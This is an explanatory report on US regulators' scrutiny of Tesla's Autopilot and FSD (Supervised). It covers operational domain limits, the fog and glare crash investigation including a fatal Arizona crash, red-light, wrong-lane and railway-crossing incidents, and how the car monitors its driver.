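Tesla told the NTSB that domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". The NTSB (2021) quoted this in a letter to the US Department of Transportation about possible rules for automated vehicles.

Tesla's view has some merit. SAE's definitions make the driver of a Level 2 car responsible for deciding whether to use the system. Drivers can see roadworks that the map lacks, and they have long decided for themselves where to use ordinary cruise control. A strict limit would also switch the system off on roads where it might have prevented a crash. If Tesla's software and an attentive driver together make fewer mistakes than the driver alone, confining the system to motorways would lose some of that benefit where most pedestrians and cyclists are.

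The NTSB answered that SAE treats the domain of a Level 2 system as limited, and that current Level 2 cars can check their location and the type of road. It blamed the Delray Beach crash on Tesla's lack of safeguards and NHTSA's inaction. Tesla is right that the driver is responsible for the choice, but a maker can still block choices that its own manual calls unsuitable. Autopilot already refused to start unless the driver was wearing a seat belt. The driver's responsibility did not protect anyone in the Williston crash, where he either did not know Tesla's advice about roads or ignored it.

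By February 2021 the NTSB had rated Tesla's response to its recommendations unacceptable and those of the other carmakers on its list acceptable. PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021) reported that the agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Musk that October asking Tesla to act on the recommendations. Homendy said that Tesla's statements about putting safety first did not fit with releasing "Full Self-Driving" software for customers to test on public roads. According to Insurance Journal (2021), Tesla had never officially responded to the recommendations. Tesla had presumably explained its view without formally saying what it would do, since the NTSB had quoted the company's position eight months earlier.

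The NTSB's request depended on NHTSA, which said it had no plans to develop a check for domain limits. NHTSA would instead use its enforcement powers if it found incidents in which a system did not perform as designed. The NTSB objected that this meant waiting for crashes. The criterion also seems to miss the point of the request, because a system can perform as designed and still crash. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to respond to crossing trucks like the one it hit at Williston.

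NHTSA later moved closer to the NTSB's view. During a longer investigation of Autopilot, it asked Tesla and other carmakers about the domains of their Level 2 systems. When it closed the investigation, it concluded that Tesla's weak checks on driver engagement did not suit Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities". Tesla could reduce that mismatch by improving the checks or by limiting where the system works. Its December 2023 recall concentrated on driver warnings and on reducing confusion about which mode was active.

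The NTSB's most recent recommendations also put less emphasis on road type. In letters sent after the Ford investigation, the NTSB (2026) asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on how to keep drivers engaged when using Level 2 systems and how to set a maximum speed based on what the whole system can handle. The agency did not again ask for the systems to be restricted to particular roads, although its overview, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, still lists the 2017 request.

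### A wide domain instead of a limit

Unlike Autopilot, FSD (Supervised) is designed to handle junctions and crossing traffic. The NTSB asked makers to keep each system within the conditions for which they designed it. A company can meet that request by restricting the system or by declaring that it designed the system for nearly all conditions. If Tesla's intended domain includes city streets and rural roads, a driver who uses FSD (Supervised) there is not misusing it as the Williston driver misused Autopilot. The dispute is then about whether the software is good enough for such a wide domain, and restricting it to the conditions Tesla chose would not settle that question.

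Tesla itself still treats some conditions, such as fog and low sun, as difficult. In a letter to Tesla about four crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal, NHTSA (2024) wrote that the drivers may not have known they were responsible for choosing the domain, and may not have fully understood what the system could do. NHTSA said it would consider whether the car gives drivers enough information to recognise, in real time, that conditions have exceeded the system's abilities.

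Tesla's position has a serious problem, because drivers can decide where to use the system only if they know that the decision is theirs and what the software can handle. The choice was fairly easy for an Autopilot driver who had read the manual and was on a motorway with ramps. An FSD (Supervised) driver would have to judge how well a neural network handles a particular junction or density of fog, and a software update may change the answer.

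### Does the design intent make it more than Level 2?

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust* (2022) that Tesla should not be able to avoid stricter rules by calling the system Level 2. The product was still called FSD Beta at the time.

Koopman and Widen start from SAE's rule that a system's level follows from the maker's design intent, even for a prototype. A Level 4 system under development remains Level 4 when a test driver watches it, because the supervision is part of the testing. They apply this rule to Tesla, which meant its software to drive whole trips. Musk kept promising that customers' cars would eventually do so unsupervised. On their reading, FSD Beta was a highly automated system under development and the owners were its test drivers. California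 required companies testing such systems to have a permit, train their test drivers and report crashes, but Tesla's customers were testing without those safeguards.

The NTSB took a similar view in its 2021 letter, writing that Tesla was "testing on public roads a highly automated AV technology" with limited oversight. It also doubted that the SAE levels adequately reflect how people use such systems.

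Tesla replies that a system that needs constant supervision is Level 2 by definition. It told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in 2020 that it expected even the finished version of its city-streets feature to remain Level 2, because the driver would still be responsible for responding to events on the road. A later product that drives without supervision would be a different feature, even if it used much of the same software. Also, if a company's ambitions could raise a system's level, two identical systems could face different rules because one chief executive had made bolder promises.

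The reply is convincing for a finished product that Tesla intends to keep supervised, but less so for software that Tesla is also developing for driverless cars. The Robotaxi service has made that goal harder to dismiss as mere ambition. Musk's promises are still weak evidence of what a particular release is for. Tesla's internal design requirements would be better evidence, because they would show whether its engineers treat the private driver as a permanent part of the system or as a temporary safeguard while the software improves.

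If regulators accepted Koopman and Widen's argument and treated the system as Level 4, Tesla could no longer leave the domain limit to the driver and would have to show what the car does when it reaches it. But regulators could also require a domain limit without changing the level. The NTSB's 2017 request for such limits was about Level 2 systems.

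## Fog, glare and dust: when the cameras cannot see enough

FSD (Supervised) has to recognise fog with the same cameras that fog obscures. Tesla's degradation detection software is supposed to notice such conditions and warn the driver when the cameras' view is too poor. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether it works. One of the crashes that prompted the investigation killed a woman on an Arizona motorway when the sun was low.

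### What happens to the image

Each pixel in a camera collects light for a fraction of a second and can hold only a limited amount. When the sun shines into the lens, the pixels in and around the sun's image fill up and turn white, so anything in that part of the image disappears. Some of the light scatters off dirt on the windscreen and inside the lens, which spreads a pale haze over the rest of the image. The camera can shorten its exposure to keep detail in the bright areas, but a person in shadow may then come out almost black.

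Fog droplets scatter light from a distant object away from the camera and scatter daylight into it, so the object fades into grey. If an object has contrast C₀ against its background, the contrast left at distance d is roughly

C = C₀ × e^(−3d/V)

where V is the visibility, here the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. If the visibility is 100 metres, a dark car keeps about 22% of its contrast at 50 metres, 5% at 100 metres and 1% at 150 metres. Dust in the air has a similar effect, but a gust across a dry field can put it in front of a car within seconds.

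NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as including only conditions that the car cannot "clear", so the investigation does not cover all bad weather. For example, wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights can deal with darkness, and a camera may be able to compensate for a bright light by changing its exposure.

### Noticing, judging, warning and handing over

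For degradation detection, the software first has to detect that the cameras' view has become worse. This is hard because an image with no visible car can mean that the road is empty or that fog is hiding a car. The software then has to judge whether the system can still drive safely and, if it cannot, warn the driver and hand over control while the driver still has time to act.

NHTSA has asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare once it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to continue or disengage, and how much time passes between the alert and the disengagement. The agency also asked whether the car brakes or steers before it hands over control, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

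A warning has to come early because a car needs a long distance to stop. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. From 70 mph, the car travels 47 metres before the driver brakes and another 70 metres before it stops. The driver needs a warning at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. With 2.5 seconds of warning, the car still hits it at about 52 mph. With one second, the car hits it before the driver brakes. These figures assume a dry road and a driver who reacts promptly. Someone who has to look up and work out what is wrong will need longer.

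Tesla could make the software warn earlier, but it would then also warn more often when nothing is wrong. NHTSA has asked about the training data, false alarm and miss counts, and cutoff points for two parts of the software, which it calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". This suggests that both are classifiers trained on examples, which score images and act when the score passes a threshold. A low threshold detects more fog, but it may also cause alerts and needless braking under a bright, hazy sky, and drivers learn to ignore alerts that are usually wrong. Raising the threshold avoids this but makes the software miss more real fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless slowing in poor visibility, and to say whether the software missed more real hazards as a result.

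### The death on Interstate 17

According to an Associated Press report carried by KQED, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023 and blocked the left lane. Two people in a Toyota 4Runner pulled over and got out to help. A 2021 Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the people who had got out, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, probably because it was already past midnight UTC.

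Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the woman, Johna Story, was directing traffic around cars that had crashed because of blinding sun glare when the Tesla, which was using FSD, hit her at high speed. Video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead, according to the car news site Carscoops. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the parties settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms.

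The police did not charge the driver. A spokesman explained that the sun had been in the driver's eyes and that glare had also contributed to the first collision. The blog post *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona* disputes this reasoning because a driver who cannot see is supposed to slow down. It notes that, according to the crash record, the driver was at fault for going too fast for the conditions.

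This case shows a weakness in relying on a driver as the backup, because low sun can blind the cameras and the driver at once. If the software and the driver each missed one hazard in a hundred, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one hazard in 10,000. When glare blinds both, the driver adds much less protection than that calculation suggests. The case does not show that FSD drives worse than a person in low sun, since people driving without it also crash in glare.

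Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, in which case an earlier report might have brought it forward by months. NHTSA (2025) later opened an audit of Tesla crash reports that had arrived months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

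### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened its investigation of about 2.4 million cars on 17 October 2024. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed Story, and another injured someone.

Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, welcomed the new approach. He told the Associated Press that NHTSA had put the responsibility on the driver in its earlier Autopilot investigation, but was now examining whether the system could detect hazards at all. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) initially defined the alleged defect that broadly, as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to" reduced visibility. By 2026 the agency had narrowed it to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Under the narrower definition,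 Tesla could fix the defect with better warnings even if the car drove no better in fog, and other road users would still depend on the driver's response.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. The analysis, EA26002, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died. The agency's table lists two crashes with injuries but only one injured person.

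NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage of the investigation. It found that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system either did not detect the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these further crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or had never detected it.

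This combination is especially dangerous. A driver who is warned that the cameras can see little may still brake for a vehicle the car has missed, and a car that still tracks the vehicle in poor visibility can brake without the driver. In these crashes both protections failed, probably because the tracking and the warning depended on the same images.

Tesla's analysis found that its update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This claim is weak even for those three, because a warning half a second earlier would affect a crash without preventing it. Tesla apparently did not claim any effect on the other six. In a second summary published the same day under the same title, NHTSA extended its concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had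 it.

There may be more such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD switched on, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. We can't calculate a crash rate for fog or glare from nine crashes in a fleet of 3.2 million cars, because nobody has published how far the cars drove in those conditions. Story's death happened before Tesla released version 12, so it is evidence about much older driving software. Investigators could learn more about the current system from the six recent incidents.

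### The letter of July 2026

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests on 2 July 2026. In one, the agency asks for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how accurately the system measures relative speed in each. Investigators could use these figures to work out how fast the car can safely go. At 70 mph, a car that needs 117 metres to stop is going too fast if it can detect a stopped vehicle only 80 metres away. If Tesla has never measured the distances, it has to provide comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to fall.

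In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is watching the road, as Tesla asks, can easily miss a silent message on a screen, but can hear a chime wherever they are looking. NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla made the alert less conspicuous, and has asked for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms.

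Another request is about whether each of fifteen quoted public statements by Tesla and Musk is accurate or implies more capability than the system has. Tesla wrote on X that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". When an X post with a video described the system as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Such statements undermine Tesla's own safeguard, because Tesla leaves the choice of conditions to the driver, and a driver who believes them has little reason to switch the system off when fog sets in.

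The request that attracted the most attention concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had given NHTSA earlier in the investigation. The agency considers the document relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a system that relies on cameras. It has asked for the emails, meeting notes, test records and original data behind the document, and for records of any tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021.

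Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches hazards cameras miss. If it does, NHTSA could argue that Tesla knew about a safety gap and sold the cars anyway. But the document's contents are not public, and its title is not enough to establish what it contains. It might describe a few incidents with the old radar, or a different function of the car. The test records would be more informative, because they could show how often radar helped and how often it caused false braking.

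Tesla had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false alarms. Answers to the questions about detection distances and the softened alert were still due on 12 August. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published the answers, and the extension is the latest step in the public file.

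On its April 2026 earnings call, Tesla responded in general terms, saying that it "did change the cameras some months ago" and that NHTSA's filings referred to older vehicles, according to the financial site MarketBeat. But Transport Topics reports that Tesla changed the cameras on older vehicles. If only new cars got the new cameras, the millions already on the road would not benefit. The engineering analysis also includes cars from model year 2026.

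### Photon counting

Tesla's main method for handling glare is what it calls *direct photon count*. In an ordinary camera, a chip called an image signal processor turns the sensor's raw measurements into a picture that looks good to people. It brightens some areas, darkens others and reduces the number of brightness levels, for example from 4,096 to 256. In the part of the image near the sun, a person and the road behind them may end up at the same level, which makes them indistinguishable. Tesla says its network bypasses this processing and works from the raw values. The name is a little misleading, because the sensor measures the electric charge that light produces in each pixel rather than counting individual photons.

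Reading the raw sensor values can recover detail that the processor would have thrown away, but not light that the sensor never measured. A full pixel gives the same maximum value whether or not a pedestrian is there. Stray light also increases the random variation in a pixel's count, which is roughly the square root of the number of photons collected. If a pixel collects 1,000 photons and a pedestrian would change that count by 100, the random variation is about 32, so the pedestrian stands out. If glare adds another 9,000 photons, the variation rises to 100, as large as the signal. Reading the raw values does not remove the glare, though the network can improve its chances of detecting the pedestrian by combining many pixels and successive images.

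According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that the method was a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation from glare. The method cannot guarantee that, and it helps less in fog, where contrast fades before the light reaches the camera. More than a year later, NHTSA was still asking which cars and software versions had the method, how Tesla had tested it in poor visibility, and whether it would have helped in each crash.

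The answer may depend on a car's age. The Model Y that killed Story was built while Tesla was fitting HW3. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that Musk has conceded that HW3's cameras and computers are not good enough for unsupervised driving. He did not say they were inadequate with a driver watching, but any fix that needs newer hardware would not work on those cars.

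### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Nearly all other companies developing autonomous vehicles add radar and lidar to their cameras. They do so because the sensors fail in different conditions.

| | Cameras | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Light from the surroundings | Echoes of its own radio waves | Echoes of its own laser light |
| Low sun | Parts of the image may wash out | Works normally | Usually works, with some interference |
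| Dense fog or dust | Range falls sharply | Range falls only slightly | Range falls sharply |
| Darkness | Need headlights or street lighting | Works normally | Works normally |
| Main weakness | Must estimate distance from images | Coarse picture, especially in older units | Cannot read the colour of a traffic light |

Radar is the most useful sensor to add to cameras for fog. A typical car radar's waves are about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little scattering. Lidar's wavelength is smaller than most droplets, so fog scatters its light much as it scatters visible light.

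Musk argues that people drive with eyesight alone, so cars should be able to drive with cameras alone, and has called lidar a "fool's errand". On the April 2025 earnings call, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he also estimated that a Tesla costs a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo car. If cheaper equipment puts a useful safety system in many more cars, it could prevent more crashes than a better system that few people can buy.

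The comparison with eyesight shows that driving by sight is possible, but it doesn't show that doing so is safe enough in fog. Drivers can lower the sun visor, move their heads or choose to slow to 20 mph, yet they still crash in glare, as in the first collision on Interstate 17. If software is meant to be safer than people, there is good reason to give it information that people lack.

Musk's stronger argument, which Tesla gave for removing the radar, is that a second sensor can make the system worse when it disagrees with the cameras. In private messages that Electrek has published, Musk wrote that cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, replied that it did, and says he received no answer on that point.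 Such radars are now widely available, so this part of Musk's case is much weaker. Before Tesla removed the radar, its engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

But the radar Tesla removed might not have saved Story, because it had trouble distinguishing a stationary car from a bridge or sign, and the Toyota was stationary. Ford's BlueCruise cars have radar, but it did not prevent the San Antonio crash, where the other car was also stationary. Radar would probably help more in fog when the vehicle ahead is moving, because even older units measure relative speed well. There is no public count of how many of the nine crashes involved a moving vehicle ahead in fog.

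Tesla could also reduce the danger without a new sensor by making the car slow down enough to stop within the distance its cameras can see. With the same braking and reaction time as before, the car could drive at no more than about 45 mph when visibility is 60 metres. In the release notes for version 15, Tesla promises more suitable speeds in bad weather, which is a step in this direction. But the software can set a safe speed only if it can estimate how far the cameras can see, and in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it often failed to detect that their view had deteriorated.

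## Red lights, wrong lanes and railway crossings

Drivers also report dangerous mistakes unrelated to fog or glare. In October 2025 NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 into Teslas that had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes with FSD switched on. It covers all US cars with the system, an estimated 2,882,566. Most of the reported mistakes happened at junctions, which a system confined to motorways would rarely encounter.

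### What the car has to get right

A car in the middle lane approaching a large junction may have eight or more traffic lights in view. One is an arrow for the left-turn lane, others face a side road, and a few belong to the next junction down the street. The system has to find the light that applies to the car's lane. If it picks the wrong one, it can drive into crossing traffic even if it reads the colour correctly.

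Reading the light can also be difficult. Many LED signals flicker too fast for people to notice, so a camera with a short exposure can capture one while it is dark. Drivers may also proceed on some red lights. In most of the United States, they may turn right on red after a full stop, and a flashing red light works like a stop sign. The system therefore has to consider both the state of the light and the car's planned direction.

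FSD also has to know which movements each lane allows. Painted arrows wear off or are hidden by queued cars, and a map may be out of date if the road authority has changed the lanes. NHTSA has asked Tesla how the system resolves conflicts between its map and its cameras, and which map version each car had at the time of its incident.

Finally, the car has to show the driver what it is about to do. If the screen shows a green light when the real one is red, an attentive driver has a chance to notice before the car moves. NHTSA has asked for a list of the alerts Tesla gives when the system takes an action that may break a traffic law. Such alerts would not help when the software mistakes a red light for a green one, because it would not detect a violation. A clear display of what the car has detected and its planned path would help in more cases, provided the driver has time to look at it.

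### The 58 reports

NHTSA began its investigation with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injured people but no deaths. According to the opening summary, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), 44 of the reports were complaints sent to the agency. The rest came from the media and from crash reports that Tesla had to file under the Standing General Order, NHTSA's 2021 order on crashes involving driving automation.

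| Reported behaviour | Complaints | Tesla's crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light, failed to stop fully or stay stopped, or misread the light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered an oncoming lane, crossed a double yellow line or tried to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane for through traffic | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The figures in the table happen to add up to 58, but NHTSA warns against adding them because some complaints describe more than one kind of mistake.

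The six crash reports about red lights are the most serious evidence. In each, a Tesla with FSD on ran a red light and collided with other vehicles in the junction. Four of the crashes injured at least one person. Drivers with a green light had little reason to expect a car from the side.

The complaints are weaker evidence, because a driver may be wrong about whether the system was on or may want to avoid blame, but some are specific. According to a Reuters report carried by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, a Houston driver told NHTSA in 2024 that the car drove through red lights and stopped at green ones. The driver added that Tesla staff had seen the problem on a test drive but did not want to fix it.

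By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla for information, the count had risen to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. News of an investigation prompts people to complain, so the increase does not show that the system had become worse in two months. To calculate a rate, NHTSA would need the miles driven each month with the system on, which it asked Tesla to provide.

### One junction in Joppa

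Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. The agency said Tesla has since taken action to address the problem at that junction, but did not describe what Tesla did.

A fault that recurs in one place is fairly easy to work on. Engineers can replay recordings from the junction, change something and check whether the car now stops. If Tesla's map had linked the wrong light to a lane, correcting the map would solve the problem only in Joppa. If Tesla retrained the network on recordings from Joppa, the car might also improve at junctions with a similar layout, with the usual risk of side effects elsewhere.

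Tesla can send a correction to its whole fleet within days, whereas every human driver has to learn a confusing junction separately. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and the United States has roughly 300,000 junctions with traffic lights. The authorities in Joppa had several incidents to connect, but at a quiet junction that few Teslas use, the same fault could go unnoticed for years, and the first clear sign of it might be a crash.

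Tesla could find some of these places earlier by looking for junctions where drivers often take over. It could then block the system there until it had a fix, much as Musk promised to keep the Robotaxis away from difficult junctions. Handing control back just before a difficult junction would create its own danger, so the car would have to warn the driver well in advance. This is feasible because junctions, unlike fog, have fixed locations.

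### When the driver has no time to supervise

NHTSA accepts that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for obeying traffic laws. Its investigation focuses on whether some of the system's actions "forestall the driver's supervision when they are unexpectedly performed". Telling drivers to pay attention will not prevent violations that a careful driver could not have stopped.

At least some of the cars that ran red lights had first come to a complete stop, which gives the supervising driver less warning. A driver can see that a car approaching a red light at 40 mph is not slowing down, but a car that has already stopped appears to be obeying the light. If it then pulls away at 2 metres per second squared, with the nearest crossing lane 5 metres ahead, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard stops it after about 3 metres, while one who takes 2.5 seconds stops it after about 8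 metres, in the path of crossing traffic.

A swerve into an oncoming lane can leave the driver even less time. If two cars are each travelling at 45 mph and are 60 metres apart when the Tesla crosses the line, they meet in 1.5 seconds, before the driver who reacted in time at the red light would have turned the wheel. NHTSA wrote that some of the reported lane changes gave drivers little notice or opportunity to intervene, and some complainants said the car had not shown what it was about to do.

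A car might stop for a red light and then drive through it for several reasons. According to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网), investigators think the system probably recognised the light and made a bad decision, but NHTSA's opening summary does not contain this conclusion. The car might instead have stopped correctly and then followed a green arrow meant for the next lane, or it might have stopped only because the car in front did. The human driving used to train the network also includes many cars that stop at a red light and then go, because people do this when they turn right on red.

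NHTSA has asked Tesla for data that could settle this. For every crash, Tesla has to supply a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation. It should include the light the system detected, whether that matched the map, the car's planned action, what the system displayed to the driver, whether it classified the driver as attentive, and when the driver steered or braked. Tesla also has to say whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Because the company has an interest in answering yes, the timelines will probably be more useful than its answer.

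An earlier Tesla design avoided part of this problem. When Tesla introduced Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control as a test feature in 2020, the car slowed for every traffic light, even a green one, and continued only after the driver confirmed. The driver therefore checked the decision before the car acted on it. Confirming was tedious, and slowing for green lights can annoy or surprise the drivers behind. FSD (Supervised) drives through green lights without confirmation, so the driver has to catch a mistake after it has begun.

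### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers were originally due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most of them to 23 February. Tesla had explained that a keyword search for possible violations had returned many unrelated records. It still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. That figure counts the records left to review, not the violations found.

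NHTSA then extended Tesla's deadline for data and video files from the incidents to 9 March. In a separate memo, it moved the deadline for answers about Tesla's own tests and software changes to 13 April. It recorded an agreement there that these answers would concern only FSD (Supervised), so they may reveal little about FSD Beta, the version Tesla recalled twice for its behaviour at junctions. NHTSA also let Tesla deliver its accounts of the individual crashes in stages up to 17 April.

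NHTSA has apparently not published the answers. In early September 2026, 新浪网 reported that the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage, and that the agency had not ordered a recall. There is no sign that NHTSA had upgraded or closed it by early December. The investigation of fog and glare is one stage further along.

### Two earlier recalls

Tesla had already recalled FSD Beta twice for breaking traffic rules. The first recall, in early 2022, covered 53,822 vehicles and concerned a feature Tesla had deliberately built to let the car roll through some four-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. The car did this only if the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less and it detected no pedestrians, cyclists or moving cars nearby. Rolling through a stop is illegal, though many people do it, and the conditions protected pedestrians only if the cameras detected them. Tesla said it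 knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature and disabled it with an over-the-air software update.

In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles after NHTSA found that FSD Beta could go straight on from a turn-only lane, pass a stop sign without stopping completely, or enter a junction on a yellow light without enough caution. The software could also respond too little to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall, again with a software update.

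The first recall was simple because engineers could switch off a feature they had written. The second, in 2023, required the car to drive better, and at least one of the faults it covered has reappeared in reports. Eleven of the reports in NHTSA's 2025 summary describe cars using the wrong lane at a junction, including going straight on from a turn-only lane. The remedy may have worked at the time, but a correction to the old planner would not automatically carry over to the network that replaced it in version 12. Somebody therefore has to check for the same fault again after a major software change.

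*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, on 6 July 2025. A 2019 Model 3 ran a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, killing the Civic's 82-year-old driver, Stephen Field. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance, but Tesla told NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted parts of its report, and it is not publicly known whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot. NHTSA counted no deaths when it opened PE25012 three months later, so it had not included this crash.

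### Railway crossings

Railway crossings have different signals from ordinary junctions. Red lights flash alternately, a thin gate comes down across the lane, and no green light comes on when it is safe to go. Some crossings have only a sign. A car also needs room on the far side before it starts across, or it may stop in a queue with its rear on the tracks. Trains are rare at most crossings, so recordings of ordinary driving show many more cars crossing freely than waiting.

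The best-documented recent case is from late August 2026. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports that car journalist Lei Xing was using version 14.3.7, then the newest release, when the car approached a railway crossing at 9 mph. In the dashcam video, the crossing lights are flashing, the "Self-Driving" indicator is on, and the train's horn is audible. The car slowed, then tried to cross, and Xing braked.

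At 9 mph a car can stop in little more than a metre, so the Tesla might still have stopped by itself, but Xing could not safely wait to find out. The horn should have been another clue if Nebot and Berrio Perez are right that version 14 takes sound as an input.

Sina and another Chinese news site, in 凤凰网's *特斯拉车主拍下惊险一幕！FSD自动驾驶时无视红灯 差点撞向火车* (2026), describe earlier incidents.

| Date | Place | What reportedly happened | Evidence |
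|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Pennsylvania | Car drove onto the tracks; a freight train hit it minutes after the occupants got out | News reports |
| March 2026 | West Covina, California | Car broke through a lowered gate without braking first | News reports |
| About April 2026 | Texas | Car broke a gate seconds before a train arrived; the driver accelerated across | Owner's video |
| August 2026 | Not given | Car slowed, then tried to cross in front of a train; the driver braked | Driver's account and dashcam video |

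NBC News has counted more than 40 cases in which Teslas failed at railway crossings, according to 凤凰网. That is too many for the problem to be confined to one or two drivers. But the count doesn't give a failure rate, because people are more likely to post a near miss than an uneventful crossing, and nobody has published how often the cars cross railways correctly.

The official record is much more limited. In September 2025, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to investigate, citing a growing number of near-collisions. NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 the next month and said in its opening summary that it would include crossings. By December, the agency had added violations of crossing signals to its definition of the alleged defect. It asked Tesla to mark every incident that happened at a crossing. NHTSA has not publicly concluded that FSD caused any of the incidents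 in the table.

Railway crossings would be among the easier places for Tesla to set a domain limit. The US government keeps an inventory of crossing locations, so the software could identify a crossing well before the car reached it. Tesla could then make the driver confirm that the track is clear, as it once required confirmation at traffic lights. This would add a few seconds per crossing and would do little for a driver who confirms out of habit. But a collision with a train is so dangerous, including to people on the train, that this restriction seems easier to justify than a ban on using the system on city streets.

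### The school-zone petition

On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones, and it opened a file on 9 October. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles, consisting of Model Ys and the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. The agency lists four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes.

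Lambert (2026) notes in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency has not yet opened a defect investigation into the claims. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it, in this case until about 21 January 2027. Videos of Robotaxis cannot establish how often private cars using FSD (Supervised) speed past schools. Private cars run related software, but their drivers can slow the car down and may also have chosen a faster driving style.

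## The human driver as the safety backup

When FSD (Supervised) follows the wrong traffic light or loses track of a car in fog, the driver has to notice and step in. Tesla monitors the driver with a camera and a steering-wheel sensor, and it suspends the system for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings. This monitoring can detect whether a driver is facing the road, but not whether the driver understands what is happening there. Several studies have found that people supervise less carefully as they get used to automation.

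### How the car checks on the driver

A cabin camera films the driver while the system is on. Tesla says in its manual that the driver cannot disable this monitoring and that it still works when the driver wears sunglasses. If the driver repeatedly looks away from the road, the car displays a warning until the driver looks back. It also displays a reminder when the camera detects a handheld device.

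If the camera does not have a clear view of the driver's hands and arms, the car periodically displays a message prompting the driver to apply a slight turning force to the steering wheel. The sensor measures only that force, so it may not detect a hand that is only resting on the wheel.

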